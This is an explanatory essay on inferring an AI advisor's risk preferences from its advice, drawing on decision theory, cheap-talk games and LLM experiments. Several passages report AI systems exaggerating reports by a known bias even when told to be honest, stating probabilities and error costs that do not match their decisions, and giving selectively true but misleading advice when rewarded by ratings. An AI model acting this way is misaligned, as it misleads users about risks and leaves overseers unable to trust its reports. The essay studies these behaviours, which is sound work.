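# How Users Infer an AI Advisor's Hidden Risk Preferences from Its Advice

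## What a recommendation reveals about the advisor's attitude to risk

Advice under uncertainty can lead someone to act when there was no need, which is a false alarm, or leave them idle when there was need, which is a miss. Any rule for giving advice trades one of these errors against the other. A chatbot that tells people to see a doctor, or to keep their savings in bonds, has made that trade whether or not anyone at the company chose it deliberately. The user usually sees only the advice, not how the advisor weighed the two errors or why. The system may be cautious for the user's sake, its estimates may be pessimistic, or its provider may fear lawsuits or earn money from a resulting sale.

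Inferring an advisor's attitude to risk from advice is a problem that patients have with doctors and investors have with brokers. Medicine, economics and the psychology of perception all worked on it before language models existed. What the advice logically implies, what users believe about the advisor, and what users then do are three separate questions. The logical question has to come first, because without an answer to it nobody could say when a user has misread an advisor.

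### Error costs and the threshold

Suppose a user has had a cough for three weeks and asks a chatbot whether to go to a doctor. The answer is "go" or "stay". The harm in question is an illness that will get a good deal worse without treatment, and p is its probability. If the chatbot says "go" and the user turns out to be healthy, the false alarm costs C_FP (FP for "false positive"): a wasted morning, a fee, some worry. If it says "stay" and the user is ill, the miss costs C_FN (for "false negative"). Correct advice costs nothing. On average, then, "go" costs (1 − p) × C_FP and "stay" costs p × C_FN. As p rises, "go" gets cheaper and "stay" dearer, and the two are level when

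(1 − p) × C_FP = p × C_FN.

Solving for p gives the threshold t, the probability of harm at which the advisor switches from "stay" to "go":

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so costs of 3 and 7 give the same 30% threshold as costs of 30 and 70. Assuming that correct advice has zero cost doesn't limit the analysis either. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that a full table of four costs, one for each pairing of decision and truth, reduces to a single threshold as long as the right decision always costs less than the wrong one.

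Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, built a training set for small language models around the same rule. The threshold for acting is 91% when a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, 50% when they are equally bad, and 9% when a miss is ten times as bad. One of their cases concerns a student who has passed none of nine courses. Unnecessary academic support has a cost of 100, and failing to step in before the student drops out has a cost of 1,000, so support makes sense when the dropout risk is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. In some versions, they replaced one of the costs with an irrelevant sentence. There is no threshold without both costs, so the correct response is to report a probability, name the missing cost and make no recommendation. A chatbot that gives a firm recommendation has therefore behaved as if it had both costs,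 even if the user supplied neither.

Medicine uses the same formula for deciding when to treat. Pauker and Kassirer proposed in 1975 that a physician should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. B is therefore the loss from a miss, and H the loss from a false alarm. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) criticize the original for leaving out the decision-maker's own values, and they add a multiplier for how heavily a given patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. A patient who minds bleeding twice as much as another, relative to blood clots, needs twice the probability of a clot before a blood thinner is worth taking. An advisor's threshold can therefore differ from a user's without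 either of them being mistaken.

### Why a low threshold is not the same as risk aversion

Economists and philosophers usually use "attitude to risk" to mean how an agent chooses among gambles. They call an agent risk averse if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) illustrates this with two bets on a fair coin. One wins 10 or loses 1, and the other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, so an agent that cares only about the average should be indifferent between them, but hardly anyone is. The paper also describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who agree that restaurant A is more than twice as good as restaurant B and that the chance of getting a table at A is about 50%. Nate decides to try for a table at A, while Kate books one at B.

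The textbook way to represent Kate's attitude to risk is a utility function that flattens as the payoff grows. If utility is the square root of money, a coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth only as much to her as a certain $25. Clatterbuck and her co-authors prefer to treat the attitude to risk as separate from beliefs and values. Decision theorists still disagree about which account is right, but on both, the attitude concerns the spread of outcomes.

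An advisor can have a low threshold without being risk-averse. Even with a linear utility function, it will say "go" at a 5% risk if it counts a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Risk aversion can also lower the threshold. If the figures from the dropout case are dollar losses from a total of $1,100, and utility is the logarithm of what remains, the threshold falls from 9.1% to 3.8%. Someone who saw only the 3.8% could not tell whether the advisor is risk-averse or counts a miss as 25 times as bad as a false alarm. But when the recommended action is itself the gamble, as with a dangerous operation, risk aversion makes the advisor slower to say "go".

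### Two honest advisors and one user

In the cough example, suppose that 70% of the people who ask the chatbot this question have a 1% risk of the illness, 20% have a 10% risk, and 10% have a 60% risk. The user knows these proportions but doesn't know which group they are in. Advisor A has a threshold of 5%, and advisor B has a threshold of 50%. Both judge every case accurately and report honestly.

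A says "go" to the 10% and 60% risk groups, which together make up 30% of all cases and have an average risk of (0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%) / 0.3, or about 27%. B says "go" only to the 60% group. Suppose the user rates the harm of a needless visit as 3 and that of a missed illness as 7, so they should go only if the risk is above 30%. When B says "go", the expected harm is 1.2 from going and 4.2 from staying at home, so they should go. When A says it, the expected harm is 2.2 from going and about 1.9 from staying at home, so they should stay at home, even though both advisors are accurate and honest.

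Often the user does not know which advisor they have. If A and B are equally likely beforehand and each is consulted 100 times, A says "go" 30 times and B 10 times, so 30 of the 40 "go"s come from A. A single "go" therefore raises the probability of A from 50% to 75%. An advisor with a low threshold says "go" more often, so by Bayes' rule a "go" is evidence of a low threshold. The implied risk of illness is 0.75 × 27% + 0.25 × 60%, or about 35%, which is above 30%, so the user should go.

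The user is therefore right to follow the recommendation, even though it most probably came from A and they would reject it if they knew that. In the one case in four where it came from B, the danger is great enough to justify following it when the user doesn't know which advisor gave it. But each time the advisor was in fact A, the user loses about a third of a unit more than they would by staying at home, which is one argument for publishing an advisor's threshold.

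If the user brings a second, unrelated complaint with the same spread of risks and hears "go" again, the probability of A rises to 90% and the implied risk in the new case is exactly 30%, which leaves the user indifferent between going and not going. After a third "go", the probability of A passes 96%, the implied risk drops to 28%, and the user should stop following "go" advice. The calculation assumes that the complaints are unrelated. Someone who asks three times about one cough learns nothing new from the second and third answers, and someone in poor health would often hear "go" from B as well.

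"Stay", by contrast, implies a risk of 1% when it comes from A and 3% when it comes from B. Both are far below this user's threshold, so the user can follow the advice without knowing which advisor gave it. It is also more reassuring from A, which is more inclined to raise the alarm. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998), following a 1985 model by Calvert, makes the general point about advisors to political leaders that a recommendation against an advisor's known leaning carries information that a neutral advisor's could not. This reasoning assumes that A and B report what they think. An advisor that foresees how the user will discount its words has a reason to choose them strategically. Economists call its messages cheap talk because they are free to send and bind nobody.

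### How closely advice can pin down a threshold

A user could not infer A's 5% threshold even from an endless record of its advice, because every threshold above 1% and up to 10% produces the same recommendations in these three groups. From the advice alone, A might count a miss as anything from 9 to nearly 99 times as bad as a false alarm. B's threshold could lie anywhere above 10% and up to 60%. That range includes the user's own threshold of 30%, so B's advice suits the user in every case even though B weighs the two errors differently.

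Laidlaw and Russell turn this observation into a theorem about what they call inverse decision theory, in which an observer watches someone make yes-or-no decisions and infers how much weight the person gives each kind of error. An emergency-room doctor reveals how she weighs needless treatment against missed heart attacks only when the diagnosis is doubtful, because any doctor would treat a patient with every sign of a heart attack and send home one with none. Laidlaw and Russell show that the number of decisions an observer needs is inversely proportional to both the allowed margin of error and the density of cases near the decision threshold, so no number is enough if no cases fall there.

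Users therefore learn least about how a chatbot weighs errors from the answers they can check most easily, those to plainly trivial or plainly urgent questions. In the example, only advice to the 10% group distinguishes A from B.

The theorem in its basic form also assumes that the observer knows the true probability in each case and that the decision-maker acts on that same probability. Laidlaw and Russell partly relax the second assumption to allow for people who ignore some of the evidence. The first is also a problem for chatbot users, who rarely know the true probability.

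### The same advice from different motives

An advisor with B's threshold of 50% would give the same advice as A in all three groups if it overstated every risk sixfold. It would take a 1% risk for 6% and say "stay", take 10% for 60% and say "go", and say "go" for the 60% group because it would regard them as certain to be ill. Yet it weighs the two errors equally and differs from B only in misjudging the risks. A new group with a true risk of 7% would distinguish it from A, because A would say "go" while this advisor would see 42% and say "stay". If it overstated risks tenfold instead, no case at any level of risk could distinguish the two, because comparing ten times the true risk with 50% is the same rule as comparing the true risk with 5%.

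An advisor may also judge risks correctly and share the user's error costs of 3 for a false alarm and 7 for a miss, but have a provider that expects to lose 50 in damages and bad publicity for every miss. The cost of a miss then becomes 57, and the threshold is 3/(3 + 57), which is 5% again. Profit can lower the threshold too. If the provider expects no such losses but earns a fee of 2.5 for each visit the advisor prompts, the fee offsets most of the cost of a false alarm, and the advisor says "go" at any risk of 5% or more.

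| Advisor | Risk it sees in a true 10% case | Threshold it applies | What would turn its "go" into "stay" in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cautious | 10% | 5% | Different views about the two errors |
| Pessimist | 60% | 50% | Learning the true risk |
| Afraid of liability | 10% | 5% | Immunity, which restores 30% |
| Paid per visit | 10% | 5% | Loss of the fee, which restores 30% |

Researchers in several fields have found that the same behaviour can fit different combinations of beliefs and preferences. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sounds or lights, each observer has a criterion for saying "yes". *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) notes that this criterion combines the observer's prior beliefs with how bad each kind of error would be. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*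 (2015) describes a program that infers an agent's beliefs, biases and preferences together, and reports that a few actions are often not enough to identify one set of preferences.

The most general and most discouraging result comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, which is the procedure, rational or not, that turns the goal into actions. They show that any goal fits any behaviour if the observer can assume any planner. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because an agent that pursues a goal competently is about as simple to describe as one that pursues the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for it. By this reasoning, a chatbot that tells people to see a doctor might want them to be ill but choose advice that works against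 that goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that behavior alone cannot reveal an agent's preferences, but their theorem is a worst case over every conceivable way of turning preferences into choices. In practice, they say, people can infer each other's preferences because they share assumptions about how others go wrong. Users can likewise learn something about an advisor's preferences from its advice, but a user who concludes "this chatbot is cautious" has assumed something about its accuracy and its interests. Caution, pessimism and fear of liability are harder to tell apart, because they can lead to the same advice and all three are ordinary things for an advisor to have.

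### What would tell the motives apart

A record of what happened to users would soon distinguish A from B, because over many cases about 27% of A's alarms prove justified, compared with 60% of B's. It would not distinguish A from its imitators, which raise the same alarms about the same people. Outcomes can help with that if the advisor learns from them. If a pessimist learns that only one in ten of the patients it rated 60% likely to be ill actually are, it should revise its estimates and stop sending such patients to the doctor. Better information would not change the other three.

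Asking the advisor for a probability along with its recommendation identifies a pessimist more quickly. A pessimist would give 60% where the others give 10%, and the outcomes would then show which estimate was right. But the advisor may not base its advice on the probability it states. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using four model configurations (GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout) on four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked for the probability of a condition and for a decision about it in separate conversations. If the stated probability captures all the model's information about the condition, then adding the decision should not improve a prediction based on that probability of whether the patient was ill. It did improve the prediction in all sixteen pairings of model and task, though mostly by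 a small amount. Knowing the decision cut the prediction error by about 5 or 6% on average for the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models, and by 15% for Llama. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that skilfully and deliberately misreported its probabilities could still pass this test. Stated probabilities are therefore decent evidence of whether an advisor is pessimistic if it reports them honestly, but weak evidence if it may be hiding its real estimates.

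Asking a model for the error costs themselves works much worse. In a companion paper on the same diagnosis tasks, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, the same group (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) fitted to each model the costs that best explained its decisions, then asked the model what costs it was using. The costs the models stated in general terms accounted for between 24% and 58% of their decisions, compared with 61% to 82% for the fitted costs. The fitted costs have an advantage because they were derived from the same decisions they explain, but that probably doesn't account for so wide a gap. A typical error was to overstate how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A chatbot of this kind that says it is very concerned about missing an illness may therefore give that concern much less weight in its decisions.

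In the remaining cases, the possible motives predict different advice, so a user can try to distinguish them by giving the advisor the true probability and seeing whether its advice changes. Told that the risk is 10%, the pessimist with a 50% threshold should switch to "stay", while A's advice should not change. The result is harder to interpret with language models. In the companion paper, models given the true probability in the prompt became more decisive and put off the diagnosis less often, but the costs that best fitted their decisions also shifted. Predictions that corrected each model's beliefs but held its costs fixed had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvement (−0.26). When Yamin and colleagues let the costs change too, the correlation was 0.75. A change of advice after the user supplies a probability is therefore weak evidence that the earlier advice came from a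 wrong belief. Yamin and colleagues also found the reverse effect in the study of small models, where merely mentioning payoffs changed the models' estimates of how likely the event was.

The clean way to test whether liability affects doctors' advice is to remove it, and American law has done so for one group of patients. Active-duty soldiers treated by military doctors on base cannot sue for malpractice, but their families can, and so can soldiers treated at civilian hospitals. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these differences, along with the closure of base hospitals that pushed soldiers into civilian care. The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according to a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Inpatients who could not sue received about 5% less care and 22%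 less diagnostic testing. There was no evidence that they fared worse, though the researchers do not regard the health results as conclusive. Doctors who order tests out of caution for the patient, or because they are pessimistic about the patient's chances, should order them whether or not they can be sued. The testing that disappeared therefore seems to have been for the doctors' own protection. Soldiers are healthier than most patients and military doctors are more often salaried, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other hospitals.

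AI developers have a comparable motive because, as Clatterbuck and colleagues point out, a system with a reckless attitude to risk exposes them to legal and reputational harm. An experimenter could look for this motive's influence by comparing a chatbot's advice where a miss might harm the provider with its advice where only the user would bear the loss. But if fear of lawsuits shaped the training, the model may have learned a low threshold that it applies everywhere, even where nobody could sue, rather than working out its maker's exposure in each conversation. The comparison would then show no difference, and the experimenter would mistake the system for a cautious one.

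## Advice from an advisor with different goals: the Crawford–Sobel game

In the cough example, users who know that the chatbot is advisor A should ignore a "go", so even people with a 60% risk stay at home. A would prefer those people to go, so it has a reason to change its advice. If it said "go" only to the 60% group, users would be right to follow it. But once they did, A would also say "go" to the 10% group, because its own threshold is 5%. The average risk among people told to go would then fall back below the users' threshold, and they would stop listening. Stronger words would not help, since A would use them for both groups. A therefore cannot tell users anything useful, even though it agrees with them about the right action in 80% of cases.

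The standard model of this problem is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In it, the user chooses from a continuous scale instead of between two actions, and the advice conveys some information as long as the two sides' goals are close enough.

### Why exact honesty unravels

The state ω is a number between 0 and 1. Every value is equally likely, and only the advisor knows the true one. Suppose ω measures how urgently a cough needs attention, from 0 (no care) to 1 (an ambulance). The advisor sends a cheap-talk message, which the user cannot check, and the user then chooses an action a on the same scale. The user loses (a − ω)², so the user's best action is ω. The advisor loses (a − ω − b)², so it prefers the action ω + b.

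In this example the bias b is excess caution, and the user knows its value. With b = 0.12, the advisor wants every user to treat their cough as 0.12 more urgent than is best for them. The model works the same way whatever the motive for the caution.

If the user believed the advisor's reports, an advisor that saw 0.40 would report 0.52 and get exactly the action it wanted. If the user subtracted 0.12 to correct for this, the advisor would do better to report 0.64. The advisor would exaggerate more after each correction, until it reached the maximum report of 1. The two never reach a point where the advisor reports exact states, the user interprets them correctly, and neither has a reason to change.

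Vague messages can survive, because a small exaggeration is no longer possible. Suppose the advisor says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at t. The user responds to "low" with the middle of the lower interval, t/2, and to "high" with the middle of the upper one, (1 + t)/2. An advisor that sees a state exactly at the boundary must find the two actions equally good, or it would want to move the boundary. Its ideal action, t + b, therefore lies halfway between them:

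t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.12 the boundary is 0.26, and the user chooses 0.13 after "low" and 0.63 after "high". An advisor that sees 0.20 wants an action of 0.32. Of the two actions it can get, 0.13 is closer to 0.32, so the advisor truthfully says "low".

The same reasoning works with more intervals. At every boundary, the advisor's ideal action must lie halfway between the actions on either side, which makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If the first has length ℓ, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, and this must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

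2N(N − 1)b < 1.

A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, and a bias of 0.12 allows up to two. At 0.25 or above, the advisor can convey nothing. These are upper limits because there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the advisor talks at random and the user ignores it. Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibrium advice takes this interval form under much more general assumptions about preferences and probabilities. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, so the theorem still holds.

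### What excess caution does to the advice

In equilibrium the user allows for the cautious advisor's bias and chooses the right action on average, so the advisor does not make the user more cautious. But the user's choices become less precise than they would be with an honest advisor. With b = 0.12, the user's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.19, compared with 0.29 with no advice and zero with an honest advisor. The advisor's average loss is 0.050, but it would be only 0.014 if the advisor could commit to reporting the exact state and the user believed it.

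Alarming advice loses the most precision, because the intervals widen in the direction of the bias. With b = 0.04 there are four intervals, of lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The most reassuring message identifies the state almost exactly, while the most alarming one covers every state from 0.51 to 1.

The user has to know b to use any of this. On hearing the most alarming message, the user should take an action of 0.63 if the bias is 0.12 and 0.87 if it is 0.01, but the advisor may use the same word in both cases. Chatbot users usually have to guess b, and the advisor may adjust its advice to what it expects them to guess.

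### When the user can only suspect a bias

Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested this in a game that resembles a sale. A consultant knows which of two projects is good and recommends one of them to a client. The client earns $10 from the good project and nothing from the bad one, or can turn down both for an alternative worth anywhere from $0 to $10. Only the client knows the alternative's value. The consultant earns a commission only if the client takes either project. Chung and Harbaugh ran four sessions of 20 students, who played ten rounds under each of four pay schemes, with a new partner each round. The results reported here are from the last five rounds of each scheme.

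When both projects paid the consultant $8, consultants recommended the bad one about one time in ten, and clients followed 79% of recommendations. In the next scheme, one project paid the consultant $10 and the other $5, and the client knew it. Consultants recommended the high-commission project in 41% of the cases where the low-commission project was the good one, and recommended the low-commission project in 13% of the cases where the high-commission project was the good one. Clients followed 45% of recommendations for the high-commission project and 77% of those for the low-commission one.

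Clients were right to discount recommendations for the high-commission project, but they discounted them too much. Given how often consultants lied, these recommendations were correct about 68% of the time. A client who cared only about average earnings should therefore have followed them whenever the alternative was worth less than $6.80, which was 68% of the time. Risk aversion might explain part of the gap, but it should also have made clients less willing to choose the low-commission project, and they followed recommendations for that project nearly as often as they should have (77% of the time, against about 82%).

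In the third scheme, each consultant had an even chance of having unequal or equal commissions, and the client did not know which. Biased consultants falsely recommended the high-commission project 56% of the time. The increase from 41% may partly be habit, because everyone had played the scheme with a known bias first. Unbiased consultants, who earned $8 from either sale, falsely recommended the *low*-commission project 51% of the time. They had learned that clients distrusted recommendations for the high-commission one.

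Clients did not seem to notice, since they followed 72% of recommendations for the low-commission project when the rate of lying justified following only 66%. Chung and Harbaugh treat this gap as an open question because they had only four sessions. But the consultants' behaviour weakens the rule that advice against an advisor's known leaning deserves extra weight, a rule Myers applied to political advisors. When users merely suspect a leaning, an advisor without one can gain from recommending against it. A chatbot that is rewarded for being followed, and whose users think it alarmist, would have a reason to tell some people who should seek medical care to stay at home.

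The fourth scheme returned to equal commissions but made one project worth more to the client ($10 if good, compared with $5 for the other). Consultants falsely recommended the project they knew the client preferred in 62% of the cases where the other was good, and falsely recommended the other in 3% of the cases where the preferred project was good. A user may therefore attribute a bias in the advice to the advisor's preferences when it reflects their own.

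Chung and Harbaugh's unbiased consultants still wanted a sale. Ballyk (2025), in *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, studied advisors who wanted exactly what was best for the user. Users had reason to distrust them, however, because a computer replaced some advisors and always recommended action 3 of three possible actions. Action 1 was what the user was already doing. Most users sensibly accepted a recommendation of 2 and rejected a recommendation of 3, so an advisor who knew that 3 was right should have recommended 2. Only 21% of advisors did so in the first round, while 63% told the truth. After twenty rounds with feedback, the share recommending 2 was still only 45%, but it rose to 78% when advisors could choose their advice separately for each way the user might respond. Most advisors could work out how to adapt their advice but didn't think to do so.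 A user who assumes that a well-meaning human advisor has toned down the message will therefore often be wrong.

### People tell more of the truth than the theory predicts

Laboratory tests of the Crawford–Sobel game itself support the same conclusion. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, a working paper published in revised form in 2006, used five states (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9) and four levels of bias. As the theory predicts, advisors conveyed less information when the bias was larger, but they conveyed more than any equilibrium allows. At the largest bias, 4 points on this scale, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the user chooses 5 whatever the advisor says. Yet the message "5" was quite informative, though inflated. When advisors sent it, the true state averaged 3.25, and it was 1 in 44% of cases and 9 in only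 5%.

Cai and Wang's users also relied on messages more than they would in equilibrium. This was not necessarily a mistake, since the messages contained more information than the theory predicts. This result does not conflict with Chung and Harbaugh's finding that clients trusted too little given how often consultants lied, because Cai and Wang's comparison is with equilibrium.

Cai and Wang found no clear learning in a session of 31 rounds. They could sort about 75% of their subjects into types by how many steps ahead they think. The simplest advisor tells the truth, and the simplest user believes it. An advisor one step up names the action it wants the user to take, because a believing user will take it, and a user one step up subtracts the bias from the advice. The gains and losses of mismatched pairs roughly cancel out, which would explain why average earnings were close to the equilibrium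 prediction even though few people played the equilibrium.

Some of this extra candour may come from how the experiments are designed. Being vague is easier in ordinary language, but *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* points out that most such experiments have advisors choose a message from the list of states, which may encourage them to exaggerate and so reveal more.

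### Language models in the advisor's role

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave the advisor's part to eight language models. Each model was told the true state, the bias and both payoffs, and had to write one short message. The study used five levels of bias, including zero, and three prompt wordings: one neutral, one telling the model to maximize its own payoff, and one stressing accurate and honest communication. Each model saw 200 states under every combination of bias and wording. The table shows how much information the messages carried, from 0 (none) to 1 (the state is fully recoverable), averaged over seven models. Llama 3.3 is excluded because 16% of its replies broke the format.

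| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Most alarming interval | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.51 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.35 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically added the bias to the true state and reported the sum, instead of giving only an interval. With b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of ω + b. The wording of the prompt made almost no difference, and the models still added the bias when asked to be honest.

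Whether such an advisor is truthful depends on who is listening. The benchmark had no human users. Instead, a statistical program fitted to each model's messages subtracted the constant and recovered the state, so the exaggeration gained the model nothing. A person who trusted the model would act on 0.52 when the truth was 0.40, which is what the advisor wants. Cai and Wang place this advisor one step above the truth-teller in their scheme and call it the liar. Someone who suspects a bias but doesn't know its size is not much better off, because 0.52 might be an honest 0.52 or an inflated 0.40.

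Hasani Balyani and colleagues also told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, to check whether they could then play it. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64%. The four models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3) never did. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals instead, only Gemini 3.5 Flash used the true intervals to any extent, in 9 to 35% of messages. The other reasoning models may therefore have been applying a textbook formula to whatever number they were given.

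These results don't show that the models prefer candour to their own advantage. Against a program that learns to undo any constant exaggeration, vagueness only adds to the advisor's losses, and switching to intervals made the models worse off in 29 of 32 comparisons. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say they did not test a setting in which vagueness pays. The prompt also gave the models their bias as a number they could add, whereas a chatbot that has become overcautious through training has no such number.

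### An advisor that learns from users' reactions

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies an advisor that learns what to say entirely from reward. It uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. For each state, the advisor keeps a running estimate of the reward from each message. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. The user knows how the advisor currently chooses messages and responds as well as possible.

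When the two sides' goals coincide, the advisor learns to communicate even if it starts by sending random messages. In the main simulations, the user always ended up with at least 98% of the benefit that full honesty would bring. Calvano and colleagues prove that when the bias is large enough to matter, the advisor never settles on any of the Crawford–Sobel equilibria. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, it used one or more catch-all messages for the highest states and nearly separate messages for the lower ones, but the meanings of the lower messages kept changing. In each of these lower states, the advisor learned to send the message for a higher state, because it led the user to take a higher action. Once the user adjusted, the message no longer had this effect, and the advisor switched to another. Both sides still did better on average than in the best equilibrium.

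This good result depends on users keeping up with changes in what the advisor's words mean. Someone who had worked out last month what "moderately urgent" meant would misread it this month. Calvano and colleagues assume that users adapt faster than the algorithm does, and they conjecture that less information would get through if users lagged. People who ask a chatbot about their health a few times a year almost certainly do lag. In further simulations where some users always took messages literally, the advisor learned to use words in their natural order, even as their meanings drifted.

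### How far the theory fits a trained chatbot

In both the equilibrium and the learning-advisor model, the advisor's payoff depends on what the user does. But many chatbots are trained on ratings of their answers, so their reward depends on the conversation and not on what happens afterwards. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) uses a small example to show how such a reward can spoil advice that is entirely accurate.

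A user can buy a safe product worth 0 or a risky one with two features, each equally likely to be present or absent. The risky product is worth 2 if it has both features and −1 otherwise, so it is worth −0.25 on average and a user without advice buys the safe one. The AI knows about both features but can mention only one, and it may not lie. Its reward is the amount by which the fact it mentions appears to improve the user's decision. Learning that a feature is present raises the apparent value of the risky product to 0.5, while learning that one is absent leaves the user buying the safe product. The AI therefore mentions a present feature whenever there is one, which happens in three of the four possible cases. The product has both features in only one of those three, so a rational user who hears that a feature is present should value the risky product at (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0, the same as the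 safe one, which makes the advice worthless. An AI that always reported whether the first feature was present would be worth 0.25 to the user on average.

In this example a trusting user loses nothing by buying, because both products are worth 0 on average. If the complete product were worth 1.8 instead of 2, the trusting user would lose money on average, even though every statement in the advice was true. Selling is not the AI's goal, and a user who asked only whether the provider earned a commission would find nothing wrong. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that judging the system on users' satisfaction after they act might avoid the problem.

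The user's side of equilibrium reasoning applies even here. The user can infer from a message what is true, on average, when the advisor sends it, whether the message comes from strategy or from training. The advisor's side is much more doubtful. In the Crawford–Sobel game, the advisor exaggerates because it expects the user to discount its advice. A deployed chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed between updates, so one user's private scepticism does not make its next warning stronger. The provider could still produce that effect over successive versions by rewarding whatever gets users to comply, in which case Calvano and colleagues' cycles are a better guide than a fixed equilibrium. A model might also work out a strategy during the conversation if its instructions stated the provider's interest. This seems less likely for a bias acquired in training, because the models that Yamin and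 colleagues questioned described their own error costs poorly.

These differences matter even to a user who knows the bias exactly. Suppose b is 0.12 and the advisor says 0.30. If the advisor adds its bias to the true state, as the models in the benchmark did, the true state is 0.18. If it is a Crawford–Sobel strategist that uses any number above 0.26 to mean "high", the user's best action is 0.63. If it wants more caution but was trained to report its estimates honestly, the best estimate is 0.30. To tell which case applies, the user needs to know what the system advised in past cases where the true state later became known.

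## Predicting how a chatbot gambles: the projection experiment

Few users have such a record. Most start with only a rough idea of how a chatbot handles risk, and that idea affects how they interpret its advice. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) measured this idea directly by asking people to predict how a chatbot would gamble on a user's behalf.

The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States in January 2025. Participants first made nine decisions for themselves about gambling, waiting, sharing and strategy, with small amounts of real money at stake. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot in the same problems. They could read the chatbot's instructions, which told it to decide for a busy user but did not mention how much risk the user liked. A prediction within 10% of the right answer earned 100 tokens, worth ten cents.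 The chatbot was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, but participants did not know which model it was.

Two of the problems were gambles, so they measure attitude to risk in the economist's sense, not the threshold at which an advisor gives a warning. In one, the person has 100 tokens and chooses how many to wager, with a 35% chance of getting back three times the wager and a 65% chance of losing it. In the other, the person has 200 tokens, with a 50% chance of getting back two and a half times the wager and a 50% chance of losing it. A wagered token returns 1.05 tokens on average in the 100-token task and 1.25 in the 200-token task, so anyone who cared only about the average would wager everything in both. The table gives the average wagers, including those of three other models that He and colleagues tested for comparison.

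| | 100-token task | 200-token task |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, for themselves | 32 | 92 |
| Participants' prediction for the chatbot | 36 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 123 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 32 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 119 |

GPT-4o was more cautious than people in the 100-token task and bolder in the 200-token task, while participants' predictions of its choices stayed near the human choices in both. A participant who believed that chatbots are generally timid or reckless would have been wrong about one of the tasks. Participants underestimated how strongly GPT-4o responds to the odds. As the gamble improved, GPT-4o increased its wager from 12% of its tokens to 62%. Participants increased theirs from 32% to 46% and expected much the same of the chatbot.

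### Two kinds of projection

He and colleagues distinguish two ways of projecting human choices onto an AI. In anthropomorphic projection, people expect the AI to choose as humans in general do. To measure it, let X be the participants' average choice, P their average prediction and Y the AI's average choice. The relative prediction accuracy is

1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|).

This measure is 1 if the average prediction matches the AI, 0 if it matches the human average, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both. It was 0.15 in the 100-token task and 0.16 in the 200-token task, and between 0.08 and 0.20 in each of the nine problems.

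The formula ignores direction, which matters in the 100-token task. GPT-4o wagered less there than people did, but people predicted that it would wager more. They therefore foresaw none of the difference, although a value of 0.15 would normally mean that they foresaw 15% of it. This is the only one of the nine problems where people predicted the wrong direction. In the 200-token task, they foresaw about 16% of the difference.

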